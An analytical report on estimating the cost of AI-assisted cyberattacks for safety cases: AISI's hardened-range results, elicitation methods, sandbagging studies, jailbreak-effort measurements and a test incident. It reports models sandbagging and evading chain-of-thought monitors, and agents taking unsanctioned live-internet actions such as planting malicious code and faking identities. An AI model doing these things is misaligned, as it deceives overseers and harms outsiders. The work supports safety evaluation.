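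As with the searches for jailbreaks, the bound applies only to the testers' method, because an attacker with a better scaffold has a different *p*. The runs also may not be independent. If the test machine lacks a tool the task requires, all 100 runs fail for the same reason and count as one piece of evidence.

Run length is a common source of error in these estimates. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models on two of AISI's ranges, found that each doubling of the computation per run added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of a plateau. Ten short runs therefore can't replace one long run if the model needs the full length to complete the attack. In joint work, AISI and Irregular also found that larger token budgets reveal higher success rates. Irregular suggests adding a safety margin to any cost figure to allow for attackers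 with better agents or techniques. The size of that margin should depend on whether the testers got the best performance out of the model.

### A hardened network for $168

Failures make up almost none of the cost in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), whereas they make up almost all of it in the Irregular examples. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range to date. Its predecessor, The Last Ones, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in April, simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route to the goal. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route.

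The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate systems, management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on individual machines. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal.

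Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details. AISI gave it only its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solve | No solve |

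All three are OpenAI models. Mathur gives the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The costs are based on OpenAI's public prices, Diario TI reports, and AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

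AISI's dollar figures are medians, but calculating the expected cost per success requires the mean. When every run succeeds, the expected cost is the mean cost per run, which one very long run can pull well above the median. For instance, if eleven runs had cost $168 each and the twelfth $1,000, the mean would be $237. Sampling error matters much less here than in the cryptography example. Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate above 78% at 95% confidence, and even at 78%, failed runs would add less than a third to the expected cost.

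Google DeepMind's survey of attack costs used a specialist's salary of $500,000, or about $250 an hour. At that rate, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra costs as much as 40 minutes of the specialist's time.

The cost of a success is harder to estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it failed. If AISI had given it twelve runs at $429 each (both figures are assumptions), the rule of three would support only a lower bound of about $1,700 per success. That bound doesn't carry over to the next model. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, Engadget reports, but GPT-6.2 Astra, which arrived only months after GPT-5.6 Sol, solved it on the first attempt.

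### What the $168 leaves out

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the price doesn't include evading them. The network had automated protection but no security staff or AI systems to respond to incidents. A Windows feature that protects stored login details was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked any patches from September 2026 or later.

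AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside, although they still had no login details. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", according to Mathur, and plans to test one starting point outside the network and one inside it in the next version. The $168 therefore covers only the part of an intrusion that comes after getting into the network.

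Other conditions made the test harder. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have, and the network had no real users to deceive and no neglected old machines. It also had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks, though it isn't obvious whether that helped or hindered the models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. Help Net Security reports AISI's view that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve the results, which AISI presents as a minimum.

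Nobody can say precisely how these effects balance out. But the true running cost would have to be more than six times the estimate to exceed even the amateur's $1,000, and more than 60 times to exceed the professional's $10,000. For networks like this one, a developer can no longer argue that the cost of computation keeps attackers away. The argument has to rest on other costs, such as those of evading the safeguards, getting into the network and dealing with defenders. OpenAI doesn't seem to claim otherwise, since it rates both Astra models critical for cybersecurity in its own framework.

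### Real software, and counting in tokens

AISI built its simulated network itself, so results on real products are also useful. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes FrontierCyber, a suite of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some solutions relied on previously unreported flaws, including one in a widely used database system.

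| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Oddly, GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The levels are predictions of difficulty, so a developer who assumes that harder-looking attacks always cost more with a model's help could be wrong. Neither model solved anything at the top level. Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This seems slightly at odds with AISI's result, probably because "hardened" covers different things. Zero Energy had good security controls but nobody monitoring them, while FrontierCyber's hardest targets are real products.

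Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were "substantially less expensive" than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token for both models, but gives no dollar amounts. With equal prices, the savings must come from using tokens more economically. The comparison leaves out failed runs, so it doesn't give the expected cost per success. On another Irregular suite, made up of long, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. For a task with those rates and an unchanged cost per run, the expected cost per success would fall by more than half.

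Assuming equal prices is useful for comparing models but not for estimating what an attacker pays, because real prices differ and keep changing. Irregular warns that a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. It recommends that evaluators either repeat their tests regularly or report token counts alongside dollar figures, which lets readers recalculate the cost at current prices.

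In the Zero Energy example, GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens for $168, or about $2.30 per million. AISI's July figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 85 cents per million, and at that price the same number of tokens would cost $62. The fall from $429 to $168 between the two Astra models could come from fewer tokens or from cheaper ones. Fewer tokens would mean that the newer model is better at the task, whereas a price cut is a business decision that the company could reverse. An attacker benefits equally from either, so a safety case has to allow for both.

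Token counts are hard to compare because models divide text differently and providers usually charge less for text the model has recently read than for text it writes. The most useful report would give the number of tokens of each kind, the price of each and the date.

### Attackers who get only one try

The analysis so far assumes that a failed run costs the attacker only money. Irregular says this assumption fits attackers who go after many systems, can try again and face few consequences when they fail. It is a poor fit for a state group with one well-defended target, because a failure can alert the defenders, close the route for good or cause a political crisis.

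A small extension of the arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance *d* of alerting the target, which then closes the route. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

*p / (p + d·(1 − p))*

If failures never alert anyone, *d* is zero and an attacker who keeps trying always succeeds. With a success rate of 1.7% and a 10% chance of an alert per failure, the attacker succeeds only 15% of the time. With a 50% chance of an alert, that falls to 3%. The formula doesn't include the attacker's budget, because more money can't reopen the route after an alert closes it. A higher success rate does help. At 59%, the attacker would succeed 74% of the time even if half of all failures caused an alert.

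An attacker with many targets can ignore most of this. If one company blocks an attack, the attacker can try another, and the average cost per success stays at $224 as long as switching costs little. The same model, with the same test results, can therefore be a cheap tool for a criminal group and nearly useless to a spy. A developer whose safety case covers both needs the expected cost per success for the criminal group and the success rate on a single quiet attempt for the spy.

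Tests have mostly measured whether an attack succeeds, not whether it avoids detection. In July AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts, so a noisy attack scored as well as a silent one. Irregular does test evasion separately, and it is the one area where GPT-6 Astra hardly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, with an average success rate of 52% against 51%. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC said Zero Energy's results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

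For a defended network, how long the attacks took in AISI's results may matter more than what they cost. According to Diario TI, Haigh expects that defenders could detect such attacks but says this helps only if they react in time. They would have nearly two days to react to GPT-6 Astra's median run. For GPT-6.2 Astra's, they would have about 15.5 hours, roughly the time between one working day and the next, and its fastest run would take less than 6.5 hours. A model trying to stay unnoticed would probably have to work more slowly.

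## Whether the model was pushed hard enough

The prices in the previous section depend on the success rate that testers reached, and an attacker who succeeds more often with the same model pays less per success. Irregular's cryptography challenge costs $3.81 a run, so a 1.7% success rate makes the expected cost per success $224. An attacker whose better prompts raise the rate to 5% pays about $76. A safety case that relies on the $224 figure would then overstate the attacker's cost by a factor of about three, and testers couldn't detect the error from their results.

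Under-elicitation occurs when testers try less hard, or less cleverly, than attackers will, which makes the estimated cost too high and the safety case too favourable. This worry is not new. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) already cited a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, among others, as evidence that prompting does not reliably bring out a model's best performance.

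### Prompts, scaffolds and retries

A small budget can go a long way. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with a fixed amount of computation and no outside help. They took an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, put it in a ready-made scaffold and tested it on 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students. It solved 58% of them on average in a single attempt. The budget was eight hours of time on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. They compared five ways of spending it:

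- making more attempts at each exercise
- allowing more commands in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its own instructions after reading its last failed attempt
- training the model on its own successful solutions
- having the model redesign the scaffold's sequence of steps

The best result was above 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40% over the baseline. Rewriting the instructions worked best, and it took only one extra call to the model per attempt. Training on as few as 33 successful solutions helped, but too much training made the model's answers less varied, so further attempts added less. Redesigned scaffolds also did better, though their scores varied a lot between versions.

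The 40% figure compares one attempt by the original agent with several by the improved one, so part of the gain comes from retries, and the cost per success may not have fallen by a similar amount. An attacker who gets only one try at a live target has to prepare on copies of it instead of retrying, and Wei and colleagues found that such preparation tends to need more computation.

The $36 also excludes labor, including the work of building the system that rewrites the instructions. Google DeepMind's survey implies a rate of $250 an hour for a specialist, so $36 would buy less than nine minutes of work. Staff time is probably by far the larger expense for a company's testers, but an attacker may avoid most of it by downloading a published scaffold.

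### Longer runs

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of longer runs. The team, mostly from AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, allowing between 5 million and 100 million tokens per run. When a model's working memory filled up, the model wrote a summary and continued.

The gains from larger token budgets varied widely. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, but nearly doubling a budget of 16 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair. Letting a model submit more than one answer added between 6 and 17 points on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

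Hacking was among the clearest cases of performance still rising at the token limit. On 71 capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Three of the five models on The Last Ones, AISI's older cyber range, were still improving at 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and describe the results as a lower bound. They also found that newer models gain more from large budgets, so a token limit that was generous for last year's model may be too low to show much of what this year's model can do.

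This testing is not very expensive for a developer. Five runs at each of the 71 exercises would use at most 17.75 billion tokens. That would cost about $15,000 per model at 85 cents per million tokens, the rate AISI's July figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the token limit tenfold could increase the cost to $150,000, which is still small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model but might be too much for an independent tester.

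More tokens don't always help, though. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests in which one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. A much larger budget hardly improved its score, so it was probably stuck rather than short of tokens. A large bill also doesn't prove that testers did well. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score on BOTS v1, a benchmark for security analysts, with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

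### Human steering

A person watching the agent can notice that it is repeating a failed command and redirect it. This ought to help, since repetition was a common failure in Wei and colleagues' runs, but neither they nor McFadyen and colleagues tested it, because both left their agents to work alone.

The likely reason is cost. At $250 an hour, 600 runs with an hour of help each would come to $150,000 in labour. The results would also depend on who was helping. A developer that tests only autonomous agents leaves out a quite plausible attacker, the competent professional who uses the model as a tool and steps in when it goes wrong.

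### Fine-tuning, and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples, can remove refusals, teach a skill, or both. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), fine-tuning raised a small open model's success rate on a single attempt from 2.0% to 7.7% on a set of hacking exercises from New York University. If a run costs the same before and after, the expected cost per success falls by about three-quarters, not counting the cost of the training.

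In a more ambitious test, OpenAI tried to make the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss models as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking before releasing them in August 2025 (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so OpenAI would have learned little about the risk by testing only the version that refuses.

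The researchers imagined an attacker who knows how to train models, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computation, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is at least the $1 million that RAND assumes a well-known criminal group can spend on one operation. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and ran it on OpenAI's own training system. One round of training brought refusals close to zero without harming the model's general ability. Further training produced a biology version that could browse the web and a hacking version that had practised on 264 exercises.

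The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It beat OpenAI's o3, an earlier closed model, by one point on one test and scored below it on the others. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version hardly improved. It did slightly better on professional-level exercises, within the margin of error, and solved none of the cyber ranges without hints. Other methods, such as choosing the best of several proposed commands, added four points at most. The agent failed mostly for general reasons: it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising ideas too soon.

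Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional exercises if it had 367 attempts at each. They thought this might be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. High is the level at which a model would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests with OpenAI and found that the biology version scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues also thank METR, which evaluates AI models, and the researcher Daniel Kang for feedback.

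This is a much more serious attempt at elicitation than testing the released model and counting refusals, but it has gaps, most of which Wallace and colleagues list themselves. The training set was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the scaffolds were basic. Scoring below o3, which OpenAI had judged safe enough, is reassuring only if OpenAI had pushed o3 hard too, and the hacking comparison used o3 as released, with no extra training.

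Spending more than $1 million on gpt-oss barely improved its hacking, while Wei and colleagues got a 40% gain for $36. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively for agent work, whereas Wei and colleagues started with a weaker model and easier exercises, and counted retries. The room for improvement seems to depend mostly on how much the developer has already done, so the testers' budget is a poor measure of how well they elicited the model.

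For an attacker, retraining is a setup cost, and like a jailbreak it costs later attackers nothing once someone posts the result online.

### Checking the methods on a known ability

Testers who fail to draw out an ability usually can't tell whether the model lacks it or their method missed it. To distinguish these cases, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They measured the full ability using the password, then tried to recover it without the password and compared the scores.

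Fine-tuning on a single good worked example often recovered most of the hidden ability in tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. With poor examples, some of the ability stayed hidden however many the researchers used. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning often worked, provided the model had reasonable attempts to start from.

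That last result matters for hacking. Nobody can supply a worked example of an attack that no person has managed, but testers can usually tell whether an attack has succeeded, so they can still reward success.

Later results are less encouraging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on larger models. Some of the models were instructed to underperform. Others came from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) and had either a password lock or a "circuit-broken" lock, which disrupts the model's internal processing. The table gives the share of correct answers, and its first two rows use the same multiple-choice test.

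| Model | How the ability was hidden | Five examples in the prompt | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | Instructions | 15.6% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Instructions | 73.0% | 63.6% |
| Mistral (base) | Password | 57.8% | 28.2% |
| Mistral (base) | Circuit-broken | 26.8% | 58.4% |

Fine-tuning and prompting with examples each did better in two of the four comparisons. A tester who had only fine-tuned the password-locked model would have found about half the capability that five examples in a prompt revealed, and would have estimated about twice the cost per success. Fine-tuning scores on that model also varied by about 17 points between training runs. Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which adjusts selected parts of the network, did better than fine-tuning on three of the four locked models they tried, but it scored below the five-example prompt on the password-locked model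 in the table.

The sensible response is to use several methods, repeat the training runs and base the cost estimate on the best score. Even then, a method that recovers an artificially locked ability may miss one that is hard to reach for some other reason.

### Underperforming on purpose

In the password experiments, researchers hid the ability. A model could also hold back on its own, which is called sandbagging. The statistics in the previous section can't correct for this, because a model that fails deliberately can fail all 600 runs, and the lower bound on cost will be wrong however many runs the testers add. Successes are still sound evidence, because a model can't solve a cyber range by pretending, so sandbagging mainly weakens inability arguments.

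*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice a model deliberately underperforming. One team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless they saw a password. A second team had to identify which ones. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. At $250 an hour, the 240 hours would cost $60,000.

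Recovering the ability was much easier than detecting that a model had hidden it. Training on one correct answer from the same test restored full performance in every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which made it a poor detector. But estimating cost requires only the model's best score, not the reason its first score was low. Training on a different task did not work, and Taylor and colleagues caution that password locks may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises naturally.

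OpenAI has since reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers. Astra controls that text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

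OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors. In its other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. So there is evidence that the model can hide an ability from this kind of monitor, but little evidence that it does so unprompted. Developers can no longer cite a clean chain of thought in a safety case as proof that the model was trying.

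A model that recognises a test might also change its behaviour without intending to deceive. It might take risks in a simulation that it would avoid on a real network, or the reverse. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which models behaved differently under evaluation.

### Allowing for what testers missed

Some gap will remain after all this, and a safety margin is the simplest way to allow for it. Suppose attackers could reach *m* times the testers' success rate at the same cost per run. The expected cost per success would fall from *c / p* to *c / (m·p)*, so the developer divides its estimate by *m*. The fine-tuning gain in *Cyber-Zero* would make *m* about 3.9 and reduce Irregular's $224 figure to about $58. The gpt-oss study would put *m* for hacking close to one.

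Choosing between these values takes judgement, because the gain depends on the model and the task. A margin based on last year's models may be too small if newer ones gain more from extra effort. If every run failed because of something an attacker could fix, such as a missing tool, no multiple will give a useful estimate, because the attacker's success rate could be almost anything.

A second approach is to extend the curve of results against spending. McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope at the testers' limit *B* as

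*g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2*

where *y* is the percentage of tasks solved and *g* is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in tokens. In an invented example, a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. Then *g* is about 10, and the same slope would take it to 53% with 500 million. At 85 cents per million, such a run costs $425, which even the amateur with $1,000 could afford twice.

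Unlike a general margin, this uses evidence from the model being tested, but the slope may change beyond the tested range. Wei and colleagues found that extra attempts and longer runs both brought diminishing returns, whereas an agent that finally gets past an obstacle can improve suddenly. The curve also describes only one method, and a better scaffold would have a different curve. A flat line may only mean that the scaffold handles long runs badly. Wei and colleagues ask evaluators to increase the number and length of attempts until results stop improving, and to show that they have. McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that reaching that point for hacking would take well over 50 million tokens a run.

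The third option is to test again later. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists events that should prompt this, including new tools connected to the model, a service that lets customers fine-tune it, and new agent software from other companies. Retesting after such events seems better than relying on a yearly test, since popular new agent software could make a test obsolete in a week. A yearly test is still useful as a backstop for changes nobody noticed.

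Retesting protects people only if the developer can act on the result. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but no developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded. An open release therefore needs a larger safety margin from the start.

### When realistic tests reach real systems

Attackers have internet access and try to avoid safeguards, so realistic testing involves giving the model internet access and switching off the classifiers. In July 2026 this setup led to actions against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software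 project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm.

The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%, went out of bounds. That rate wouldn't hold for every test, because some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, and AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet. Still, a tester who repeats a task hundreds of times to narrow a cost estimate risks an incident on each run.

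In the same month, according to OpenAI (2026), an error in Irregular's set-up gave models internet access during exercises that were meant to be offline. The name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and blamed an error in an outside tester's environment. Reuters reports that the company then paused external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them with new safeguards by the end of August.

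Realistic elicitation therefore requires live monitoring and tighter network controls as well as computation and staff. It may also harm outsiders, and it can lead to weeks in which nobody outside the company tests its new models for hacking ability. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants alerts about worrying behaviour to reach its safety teams within 30 minutes.

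These precautions can also bring under-elicitation back. Some security experts told Insurance Journal that sealing models off may hide what they can do. An instruction not to deceive anyone has the same effect, because a criminal wouldn't give it. Testers can recover some of the realism safely. Wallace and colleagues let their hacking agent browse the web but blocked sites with solutions to the exercises, and a similar filter could limit an agent to downloading tools. Testers can also simulate people and projects for the model to attack. In September, AISI used simulations to study unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers and found that GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models. But a simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one, so a success rate measured this way still needs a margin.

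## What it costs to get past the safeguards

GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network for $168, but AISI had switched off its safeguards first. Someone using the released model has to get past those safeguards. When computation is this cheap, a safety case depends mostly on how difficult that is. Evaluators have measured the difficulty in hours of expert work, in dollars and in units of computation. The results can differ by a factor of a hundred between models, and they all depend on what the tester counted as success.

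### Building an evasion cost curve

Clymer and colleagues describe a full procedure for a hypothetical developer, so their paper contains no measured hours. Experts on the threat first write harmful requests that cover each stage of the route to harm, in about the proportions a real attacker would need. Testers then try to get the safeguarded model to answer them, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the unguarded model's answer). Each tester's evasion cost curve plots the requests they have got answered against the hours they have spent evading safeguards.

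A curve showing total time against number of answers is more useful than a single time because attackers need different numbers of answers. Suppose one tester searches for 40 hours, finds a universal jailbreak and then needs ten minutes per request. Another never finds one and spends three hours on each request. Five answers take the first tester about 41 hours and the second 15 hours. Fifty answers take the first about 48 hours and the second 150 hours. At these rates, an attacker who needs fewer than 15 answers would finish sooner by working on each request separately, and a safety case based only on the time to find a universal jailbreak would overstate the time this attacker needs.

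The choice of requests can make the measured cost too high or too low. If the experts leave out an easy route to harm, the measured cost is too high. The developer may substitute safer requests for those too dangerous to show testers, but it then has to show that the safeguards treat both kinds alike. If the classifiers block the substitutes more strictly, the measured cost is again too high. Clymer and colleagues also withhold the requests from the team that builds the safeguards, which could otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. Letting testers start with the easiest requests makes the measured cost too low, because a real attacker needs particular answers and can't skip the hard ones.

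The choice of testers matters at least as much. The hypothetical developer uses contractors with a record of evading safeguards, as well as bug bounty participants. The contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for success, while the bounty participants are paid only if they succeed. None of the contractors owns shares in the company, since a shareholder might not want to delay a release. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others, to discourage low effort. Testers get everything the assumed attacker would have, including the internet, other AI models, a cash budget and access to black markets, and they know at least as much about the safeguards as the attacker would.

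The attacker in this safety case is a novice, so skilled testers should succeed sooner than the attacker would. The estimate should therefore be too low, which errs on the side of caution. But it would be too high for an experienced criminal group if that group worked faster than the testers, which is possible.

Testers also get feedback that attackers lack. They can submit an answer every few minutes and learn its score, while a novice with a wrong answer might lose weeks before finding out. Clymer and colleagues consider penalising wrong submissions to make the test more realistic. The penalty works only if the testers don't already know the answers, and they probably would after months of repeated testing.

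The developer then combines the curves into a distribution and extends it beyond the tested range. An average would hide the fastest tester, who matters most. If nine people take 100 hours each and one takes eight, the average is about 91 hours, but the nine slower times no longer matter if the fastest person posts the method online.

The update schedule in Clymer and colleagues' test looks less cautious than they suggest. Their developer updates its safeguards against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. Because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole request set before the next update, the test also includes an update after every three answers. This is fair if a real attacker can use only three answers a day, as a novice working on a slow project might. A hacking agent running overnight needs far more, and for that attacker the extra updates would make the safeguards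 look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply to harms that need few requests or happen quickly.

### What account bans add

Clymer and colleagues test bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and produce more erratic results. In the main test, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue. It adds hours to their total each time, so they still have a reason to be careful.

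A second team estimates how many hours to add for each ban by trying to get past the developer's identity checks and open new accounts. For example, if a tester spends 20 hours on jailbreaks and triggers eight bans that would each take six hours to get around, the total is 68 hours, 48 of them from bans. An error in the six-hour figure would then affect the total more than an equal error in the jailbreaking time.

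That figure is also harder to measure. The second team can't break the law, so experts have to estimate how much time illegal methods would save. If they overlook a cheap supply of accounts, the figure will be too high. Counting a fixed number of hours per ban is accurate only if the eighth new account takes as long to get as the first. A novice with one identity may never get a third account, while a criminal who buys accounts in bulk may lose only a few minutes to each ban.

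The developer needs to run this test only once for each set of identity checks. It could also take the figure from existing studies, but a figure measured on someone else's identity checks may not apply to its own.

### AISI's measured hours

AISI has published some of the few measurements of the effort needed to get past safeguards. It reports finding universal jailbreaks, which it defines as techniques that override safeguards "across a range of harmful request categories", in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. For biological misuse, the time its experts needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Xander Davies of AISI, in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, gives what appear to be the underlying times, 10 minutes and 7 hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the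 same rise as one between model generations.

AISI later tested the safeguards OpenAI built around GPT-5.5 to block cyber misuse. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| Target | What counted as success | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse | About 10 minutes, then about 7 hours |
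| One model | Jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Jailbreak for other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Universal jailbreak for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks | 6 hours |

The second and third rows, also from Davies, show how much protection can vary within a single model. A developer that quotes the five hours in a safety case about hacking would overstate the time needed to get past the safeguards by a factor of 30 if hacking requests fell in the less protected group. Davies says the improvements come from effort and investment, such as separate classifiers around the model. A model's capability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance, so a developer can't assume that a smarter model will be harder to jailbreak.

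At Google DeepMind's specialist rate of $250 an hour, the seven hours would cost $1,750 and the six hours $1,500. The amateur with $1,000 couldn't pay for either, but the novice with up to $30,000 could. The cost is also a one-off, so if a $1,500 jailbreak kept working, an attacker who used it for nine intrusions would spend about $167 per intrusion on evasion, roughly the computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. This comparison mixes two models with different safeguards, so it gives only a sense of scale.

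OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI's test of GPT-5.5, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Getting past the released model's safeguards may therefore take more than the six hours spent in the test. The testers also jailbreak models professionally, so a beginner working alone would probably take longer.

### Hours that end without a find

Anthropic's figures are much larger but measure something different. In 2024 the company began testing its first constitutional classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers against written rules. In a bug bounty that ran for about two months that year, participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get ten forbidden questions answered with a single jailbreak, and nobody succeeded. The prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a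 public demonstration of a more usable version, and one participant found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

In January 2026 the company reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a newer version, making 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, which in this case meant a method that got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

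An attacker may need far fewer than the 1,700 hours that testers spent without finding a jailbreak. Even if every hour had an equal chance of success, the rule of three would put the lower bound on the average time at about 570 hours. Testers also differ in skill, so a skilled attacker could need much less time than that. Suppose 170 people worked ten hours each, and only three of them were skilled enough to find a jailbreak, at an average rate of one per 40 hours of work. Those three worked 30 hours in total, so there is a 47% chance that nobody would find a jailbreak in the full 1,700 hours, even though a skilled attacker needs only 40 on average.

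The people and rates in that example are invented, but it shows why a developer should report how the hours were spread across testers and how long the best testers searched without a break. Ten hours each from 170 people reveals little about what one of them would find in the second month, after learning how the classifiers react.

The number of attempts is even harder to interpret. The 198,000 attempts averaged nearly two a minute, which suggests automation or many small variations on the same idea. A thousand near-copies of a failed attempt add almost no evidence, so it could be misleading to treat every attempt as an independent trial and calculate a success rate below one in 66,000.

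A strict definition of success can also make safeguards look stronger. An attacker who needs only two of the eight answers would be satisfied with a method the test counts as a failure.

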